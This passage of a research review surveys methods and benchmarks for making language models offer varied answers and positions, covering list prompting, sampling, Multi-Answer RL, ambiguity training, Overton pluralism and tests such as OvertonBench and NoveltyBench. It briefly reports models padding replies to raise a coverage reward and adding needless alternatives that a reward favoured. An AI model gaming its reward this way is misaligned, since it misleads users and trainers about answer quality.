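Most of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list. An ordinary list achieves 89% of the improvement that a list with probabilities does for jokes, and about 60 to 65% for poems and stories. But people who rated pairs of stories found those from an ordinary list hardly more varied than separately written ones (2.76 against 2.74 on a four-point scale), while those from a list with probabilities scored 3.06. Asking for probabilities lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, though less in larger models, and having the model reason first mostly prevented this.

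The advantage of asking for probabilities may not extend to factual lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a test on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%.

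The stated probabilities could also mislead. For a joke, a probability of 0.18 indicates roughly how typical the joke is. Someone who saw the same number beside a diagnosis would take it as the chance of having the disease, but nothing in the method makes it an accurate estimate of that chance.

### Drawing more replies

Software can instead generate several replies separately. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking for a list and with asking for one answer at a time while the model could see its earlier ones. With equal budgets, both of these methods produced more varied answers than separate generation, at similar quality.

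Raising the temperature increases diversity less than one might expect. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two faults found across 14 models. One is that models don't reliably rank valid next tokens above invalid ones. Software often discards all but the most likely tokens to avoid nonsense, but when the ranking is wrong, any cutoff either excludes valid tokens or lets invalid ones in. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid texts are still possible.

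The other fault is that a few valid tokens have nearly all the probability, while a very long tail mixes valid and invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability into that tail, and much of it goes to invalid tokens. For example, when a model names a random American state, it ranks the valid tokens first but gives a few of them far too much probability.

To measure how much the ranking fault reduces variety, the researchers used a filter that allowed only valid tokens, and applied it to just the first two tokens they drew. This raised a measure of diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The filter was imperfect because it relied on a language model to judge which tokens were valid. Still, the result suggests that models can produce valid alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking.

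### Too little variety and too much

More variety is not always better. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent replies match, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

A model that misjudges how people split on a question can give answers that are either less varied or more varied than theirs. If people split 50/50, two people picked at random agree half the time, and any error in the model's split makes its answers agree more often. If the model splits 60/40, two of its answers agree 52% of the time. But if people split 90/10, two of them agree 82% of the time, while two answers from a model that splits 80/20 agree only 68% of the time.

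The researchers trained four small models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to pick an answer. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was already close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. However, training on small sets of examples could move the ratio further from 1, and it raised the fourth model's ratio to 2.2 on one survey.

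In a similar experiment with computer programs, two models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Training brought all four closer to the human level. The human programs had all passed as correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so some of the models' extra variety may have been mistakes.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most ten percentage points. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a small divergence. If people split 60/30/10 and a model gives 60% to the answer that only a tenth of them chose, the ratio can still be exactly 1.

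Training a model to give each answer as often as people do is sensible for simulating a survey, but on factual questions it would teach the model to be wrong as often as the public is. It also adds variety only across users, since each reply still contains one answer.

### Rewarding several correct answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Answer RL, a method that rewards a model for a list of answers. The model reasons about several possibilities and then gives a fixed number of different answers, usually three. Its reward is the number of correct answers, or zero if it repeats one.

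A second version also trains calibration, so that an answer the model gives a confidence of 0.3 turns out right about 30% of the time. The model states a confidence q for each answer, and the reward becomes

Σcᵢ − (1/K) Σ(qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't. The subtracted part is called a Brier penalty, and it makes honesty the best policy. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 leads to an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.9 leads to one of 0.57.

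One of the paper's examples is a 61-year-old man with a fever and chest pain who is coughing up blood. The model answered pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). The dataset lists nine plausible conditions, which include pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The squared errors are therefore

- 0.45² = 0.2025 for pulmonary embolism
- (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 for pneumonia
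- (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 for tuberculosis

Their average is about 0.42, so with two correct answers the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58. The order of the answers doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by putting its best answer first.

Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks: diagnosis, trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed, and short programming problems. The table shows the results without the Brier penalty. For the model trained to give single answers, a set is three separate replies. (The paper defines the number correct as a fraction of the set, but some values exceed 1, so they appear to be counts out of three.)

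| Task | How the model produced three answers | Number correct | First answer correct | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, separate replies | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Multi-answer training | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Trivia | Single-answer training, separate replies | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
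| | Multi-answer training | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Coding | Single-answer training, separate replies | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Multi-answer training | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

In diagnosis, the Brier penalty raised the number of correct conditions the user sees from 0.65 to 0.77 but lowered first-answer accuracy from 0.55 to 0.43. The list format seems to be responsible for the drop, because accuracy fell just as far when the researchers merely asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses (middle row). A doctor who considers all three suggestions might accept this trade-off. It is worse for members of the public, who often fail to pick out a relevant condition even when an assistant mentions it.

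In coding, the first answer improved as well, from 0.29 to 0.49. But the single-answer model was a weak baseline, since the untrained model already scored 0.34 when asked for three programs. The scores also make the programs look more varied than they were, because two programs counted as different if their structure differed at all. In the paper's example, two of the three programs use the same method and differ only in which intermediate value they store.

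The Brier penalty made the model's confidence in its first diagnosis almost perfectly calibrated. It worked less well on the trivia questions. The right answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, yet the model tended to give them confidences that added up to 100%.

### Requests with more than one reading

Multi-Answer RL gives three answers even to a question that needs one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, let the number of answers vary. Their model states each interpretation of a request and gives an answer for it. If asked to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, it would write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The user can then immediately see which answer fits what they meant.

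For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model gave. For a clear question, it is the share of the model's answers that were right, so adding one unnecessary alternative to a right answer halves the reward. For training, the researchers needed only the valid answers, not written-out interpretations of the question.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model separately on database requests and on questions about a passage of text. On ambiguous database requests, the trained model gave every valid answer 74.1% of the time, compared with at most 16.0% for GPT-5.4, which was given only instructions. On the text questions, it did so 61.0% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the same model given only instructions. In a sample of ambiguous questions, human judges found that about 90% of the interpretations the model stated matched the answers it gave for them.

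Training also led the model to treat some clear questions as ambiguous. On clear questions about a text, only 40.7% of its answers were right, largely because it added unnecessary alternatives. A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a model cannot distinguish questions with one valid answer from questions with two. Giving two answers scores 1 if the question is ambiguous and ½ if it is clear, while giving one scores ½ if it is ambiguous and 1 if it is clear. Giving two therefore scores higher on average whenever more than half of such questions are ambiguous.

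About 11% of the original text questions were ambiguous, but Saparina and Lapata repeated these until they made up three-quarters of the training examples. When trained on the original mix, the model found all the valid answers to only 15.5% of ambiguous questions, but 82.1% of its answers to clear ones were right. How readily the model offers alternatives thus depends heavily on the share of ambiguous questions its trainers choose.

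### Covering the positions on a disputed question

For questions about values, researchers can reward a model for including more of the positions people hold. Overton pluralism is the aim of setting out all the reasonable positions in a reply, named after the "Overton window" of socially acceptable views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models on descriptions of everyday moral situations, each with a list of at least five perspectives. The models write their own list of perspectives and then a readable summary.

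The model can earn a reward of up to 1.5 for covering the perspectives on the reference list, up to 0.3 for making its own perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for the format. A separate model judges which perspectives match, and each can match only once, so rewording a point doesn't earn credit twice. Without the reward for distinctness, replies kept getting longer as the model padded them to raise its coverage. When the researchers made the distinctness reward much larger, coverage fell.

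On the researchers' own test, a trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 for coverage, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 even when explicitly told to include many perspectives. The small model's lead may partly reflect practice with that dataset's style. On a benchmark from other researchers, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 0.441 against 0.428, but training had raised the small model's score from the 0.337 it got with instructions alone.

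The reference perspectives are also a weakness. A language model wrote most of them and people reviewed them, so a position the language model omitted would earn no reward. Since every situation came with at least five perspectives, the training included no questions with only one defensible answer. The reward also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for a perspective, which makes the method risky for questions like whether vaccines cause autism.

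### Replies that differ enough to reveal preferences

A model can also learn from people who want different things, but only if those people have different replies to choose from. Researchers at Meta surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries before releasing a dataset called Community Alignment in 2025. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 models did.

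The difficulty shows up in the usual formula for learning from comparisons, in which the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When a person compares two replies, only the difference between their scores for the two matters. Suppose each score includes w times the weight the reply gives to tradition. If both replies give tradition the same weight, the w terms cancel, and no number of such comparisons will show whether the person values tradition or dislikes it.

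Narrow models often produce pairs of replies that take the same position. If a model takes one position 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two independent replies differ in position only 9.5% of the time. When people compare the other pairs, their choices mostly reflect their tastes in wording. Meta's researchers therefore had the model write the candidate replies together and told it to make them reflect different values. Training methods then learned people's varied preferences much better, and the team used this approach to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons.

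An assistant trained on varied preferences can still give everyone the same reply. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% another, a company that trains its model on a single average score will teach it to always give the first. To reflect the disagreement, the company would have to keep separate scores for different people or groups, or reward replies that include both positions.

### Cost, quality and control

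These approaches differ in what they cost and in who can use them.

| Approach | Main cost | Effect on quality | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing separate replies | A full reply for each answer | More nonsense at high temperatures | Companies and developers, though users can ask again |
| Asking for a list, with or without probabilities | One longer reply | Sometimes slightly worse writing | Anyone who writes the prompt |
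| Training on people's answers | Thousands of examples | Variety closer to people's, but worse with too few examples | Whoever can train the model |
| Reinforcement learning | Training runs, and questions with known sets of answers | More valid answers, sometimes a worse first one | Whoever can train the model |

Asking for several answers in the prompt is the obvious place to start, because it takes little effort and works with any assistant. But users have to realize that there are alternatives worth asking for. A company can solve this by putting the request in the assistant's hidden instructions, but then every user gets a list, including those who want a single answer.

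Training can change an assistant's answers without users having to ask, and it need not be expensive. Saparina and Lapata used five graphics processors, and all the training experiments described here used small open models. However, users can't train a commercial assistant themselves, and these experiments don't show that the gains would be as large for the biggest models.

### Learning when to offer several

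A model that has learned to produce alternatives may still produce them at the wrong time. Verbalized sampling uses a prompt that requests five replies for every question, and Multi-Answer RL fixes the number of answers in advance. Training on people's answers changes how often each answer appears but never puts two in one reply. Only Saparina and Lapata reward a model for recognizing when one answer is enough, and their method handles unclear wording, not missing evidence or conflicting values. It also requires a record of every valid answer to each training question.

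Training could go further by letting the model choose K and penalizing it for each answer. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and every answer subtracts 0.15, an answer is worth listing only when its chance of being right is above 15%. A model with accurate probabilities would then write longer lists when it was less certain, much as conformal prediction does.

Someone would still have to set the charge. A doctor who wants to rule out rare diseases might choose 0.01, while someone picking a film might choose 0.4. No charge would work for a question such as assisted dying, because the charge has to be compared with each answer's probability of being right, and positions on assisted dying have no such probability.

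## Testing whether alternatives are offered at the right time

Most benchmarks can't measure whether a model offers alternatives at the right time. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% judged a model by a single reply or by the best of several.

Suppose a test includes the question "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and the only answer in the key is "Mexico". A reply that gives Mexico by population and Argentina by area is better than plain "Mexico", but it can't score higher. A strict marker would reject it for including an answer that isn't in the key. A lenient marker, who accepts any reply that contains the right answer, would give full marks to a list of every country in Latin America. Counting different answers doesn't work either, because a model can raise the count by adding bad ones.

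### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) set out two measures that have to be used together in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Both compare the positions in a reply with a list of positions that people support.

Coverage = supported positions in the reply / all supported positions

Validity = supported positions in the reply / all positions in the reply

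Suppose people hold five positions on whether a city should close its centre to cars. A reply gives four positions, three of which are among those five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%.

| Reply | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| One supported position | 20% | 100% |
| Four positions, three of them supported | 60% | 75% |
| Ten positions, including all five supported ones | 100% | 50% |

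Testing only for coverage would favour the padded reply with ten positions, while testing only for validity would favour the reply with one position.

Paraphrases can distort both figures. If the reply with four positions restates a supported one and the marker counts both versions, validity rises to 80% (4/5). If the list splits a covered position into two, coverage rises to 67% (4/6). Markers therefore have to merge duplicates before counting.

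Whether an answer is valid in this sense depends on whether people support it, not on whether it is true. A survey asking if vaccines cause autism would put "yes" on the list of valid answers, and a model would then gain coverage by presenting "yes" as a reasonable position, which is false balance. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which defined Overton pluralism, warned that this could happen if researchers set the range of reasonable positions badly.

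### Asking people which positions they hold

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, a test that gets its list of positions from 1,208 Americans. It has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on wider values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person answered three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one position. A reply covers a position if that group's average rating of the reply is at least 4.

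On gun control, for example, there were six groups, so a reply that represented two of them would have a coverage of 33%. A second version of the score weights each group by its share of the participants. If the reply represented the largest group and a small one, which together included about two-thirds of the participants, this score would be about 66%.

The eight models' average coverage ranged from 35% for Gemma 3 to 42% for DeepSeek V3. A model that represented exactly one position per question would have scored 17%. Together, the eight models covered 69% of positions, counting a position as covered if any of them represented it. On the weighted score, the models averaged 48%, less than the 52% they would have got by representing only the most popular position on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether a reply represents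 them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

A score of 100% would not be a sensible target. About 60 people answered each question, and on the question about firing government workers, the algorithm sorted them into 19 groups averaging about three people. Few readers would want a reply that satisfied all 19. OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for adding positions that nobody holds.

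Which model did best depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on political questions but was significantly below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 showed the reverse pattern. Models that people had rated as politically neutral in an earlier study tended to have lower coverage. This could happen because a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most positions. But the comparison included only seven models, so the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance.

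To score newer models without another survey, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate the replies. On the political questions, predicted coverage was 35% for Grok 4, 33% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of 11 models. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted scores and participants' scores. However, the researchers replaced participants' ratings for only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison were apparently identical. When all eight original models are ranked by predicted score, the correlation with participants' ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh in participants' ranking to first. The newer models' scores are therefore rough estimates.

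Researchers can also collect the positions to test for from existing discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's comments into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's reply covered. Replies covered fewer of the claims when the user revealed a belief of their own. A test that leaves out users' beliefs may therefore overstate how many positions an assistant gives to someone whose opinions it knows.

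*Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (Fane and Surdeanu) collected 1,139 claims that sources or authorities disagree on, all from Wikidata, a public database. None of the four models tested reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting models reason first hurt more than it helped.

### Telling one opinion from another

To calculate coverage or validity, a judge has to recognize when two passages express the same opinion. *Perspectra*, by Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), tests this skill. Its reference answers come from Kialo, a website where people organize debates into arguments for and against a claim. The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics and had GPT-4o expand each one in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. They then gave 12 models three tasks, with 500 examples of each.

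| Task | Best model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count the different opinions in a text | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a text to the opinion it expresses | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Say which side a mixed text mostly supports | 76.4% | 85.6% |

A different model was best at each task. The only OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so current assistants may do better. On the 47 texts whose opinions every model miscounted, 71.5% of the answers were too high, mostly because models counted paraphrases as separate opinions. A judge that made this mistake would give a repetitive reply credit for variety. But people miscounted more than half the time, and their average error of 1.01 opinions was slightly larger than the best model's 0.94.

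Nie and colleagues' test is about understanding several opinions, and a model could do well on it without ever offering an alternative.

### Variety across separate replies

NoveltyBench measures how much a model's replies vary when different people ask the same thing. The researchers wrote 100 of its 1,100 requests and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every request ten times. Two replies count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names doesn't count as different. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of replies to train a classifier that makes this decision, and its labels matched theirs on 79 of another 100 pairs.

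The second score also includes quality. It assumes that after each reply the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. For k replies, the score is

(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of reply i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the reply differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives the same excellent reply ten times, with a quality of 8, scores about 1.8. One that gives ten different mediocre replies, each with a quality of 5, scores 5.

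| Model | Different replies out of ten | Score including quality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most varied replies, but many were poor, and it scored below GPT-4o once quality counted. (The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website puts every model's number of different replies exactly one higher, so one of the two counts is probably off by one. The ranking is the same.)

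The researchers also answered their own 100 requests, together writing eight answers to each. These varied more than most models' replies, even though all the writers worked or studied at the same university. This is a small but direct comparison with people, which the studies of similar answers described earlier lacked.

The leaderboard's scores all date from March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects published results for many models but has no NoveltyBench score for Gemini 2.5 or any of the Claude 4 models it lists.

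Every request in NoveltyBench is supposed to have many good answers. If researchers scored the question "What is the capital of France?" the same way, a model that correctly answered "Paris" ten times would get a low score.

Replies can also become more alike while each one becomes more varied. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that much of the drop in variety between models' replies after post-training came from dropping irrelevant text and from writing longer replies that combined several of the original model's answers. A test that only compares replies with one another would record this change as a loss, while a test of how much each reply covers would record a gain.

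### Knowing when a question is unclear

The tests that come closest to measuring timing use ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists each question's possible readings and their answers. Asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given a question to answer, the models nearly always answered without asking what the user meant. The Claude models asked most often, on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

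The models may be less able to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones than the paper's title implies. Most labeled ambiguous questions correctly more often than clear ones, but a model that called every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right without being able to distinguish the two. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labeling about 90% of the clear questions but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Its average was less than 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Su and Cardie also sorted replies only into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that answered two readings of a question, which can be the best reply, would have counted as an ordinary answer. The models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, so newer ones may ask more clarifying questions.

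*What Is a Clarification?*, published in October 2026 by Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), presents a method for choosing between answering, asking and declining to answer. One of its examples is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers, several times over.
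2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 film".
3. It answers each rewritten question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model reliably returns to it.
4. If no answer is left, the assistant declines. If one is left, it gives that answer. If two or more are left, it asks what the user meant.

With five lists, four candidate answers and ten attempts at each rewritten question, this method takes 49 calls to the model per question.

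Tang and colleagues first tested whether the method finds the right set of answers. They used the F1 score, which combines coverage (C) and validity (V) as 2CV / (C + V), so the reply that scored 60% and 75% on these would get about 67%. On AmbigQA, a mid-sized Qwen model scored 24.5% when it listed all plausible answers once and 46.3% with CircleClar. GPT-5.5 rose only from 46.9% to 49.3%. On ambiguous database requests, GPT-5.5 did better with the simple list (52.0% against 48.6%). Strong models may therefore not need such an elaborate check.

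The researchers then scored models' choices among the three actions by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the three kinds of case. Suppose a model should answer 80 questions, ask about another 15 and decline 5. If it always answers, it is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 33%, because it fails every case of the other two kinds. CircleClar did best in most tests, while just telling a model the rule helped little.

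However, the right action in this test depends on what information the model has. A model that has information only about the 2016 film should, by this standard, answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking. Tang and colleagues argue that it has no alternative to act on, but a user who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong answer. The method can also keep a false answer if the model repeats it consistently. And since the method always has the model ask a clarifying question when two or more answers remain, it doesn't test whether listing them would serve the user better.

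### What a test of timing needs

A test of timing has to include both questions that should get one answer and questions that should get several, because whether similar answers are good or bad depends on the task, as Jain and colleagues explain in their work on homogenization.

The best test uses pairs of questions on the same topic, so that a model can't pass just by recognizing the topic. For example, a model should give several positions on "Is abortion morally acceptable?" but one answer to "Is abortion legal at 14 weeks in France?" AmbigQA already has such pairs for unclear wording, including 2,460 precise rewrites of the 575 ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample. None of the tests described here has such pairs for questions of values or taste. People also need to check the labels, since researchers can overlook an ambiguity.

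The test then has to penalize both missing and needless alternatives, and report the two errors separately. Suppose it has 100 questions that need alternatives and 100 that don't. Model A offers alternatives on 80 of the first group and 30 of the second, while model B offers them on 60 and 5. If the two groups count equally, B is slightly better (77.5% correct against 75%). But if three-quarters of real questions need alternatives, A is better, by 77.5% to about 69%. A single total would hide this dependence on the mix of questions.

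The test also needs to measure coverage and validity, because well-timed alternatives are of little use if they are bad. If a model marks the answers, people should check its marks, especially on positions where it may be less reliable, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend. The table shows which parts of the test existing tests include.

| Test | Has questions that need one answer | Counts both errors | Penalizes bad extra answers | Compares separate replies |
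|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | No | No | No | No |
| NoveltyBench | No | No | Partly, through quality scores | Yes |
| Su and Cardie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Saparina and Lapata's scoring, which they used for training, also penalizes both errors and bad extra answers, but only for ambiguous requests.

The least developed part of this testing is a measure across many users. Suppose people support four positions, and two models each give two of them per reply. One model always gives the same two, and the other picks two at random. Both have a coverage of 50% on every reply, but only the second model's users, taken together, see all four positions. To detect this difference, researchers would have to calculate coverage across many replies to the same question as well as for each reply. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*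 (2026) comes close by comparing how perspectives are spread across whole collections of human and model texts.

Repeated replies to one prompt only approximate what different users see, because users word their questions differently and their assistants may remember their opinions. Pooled figures can also hide errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall figure of 50%. A test across users therefore has to vary who is asking and report what each group sees as well as the total.
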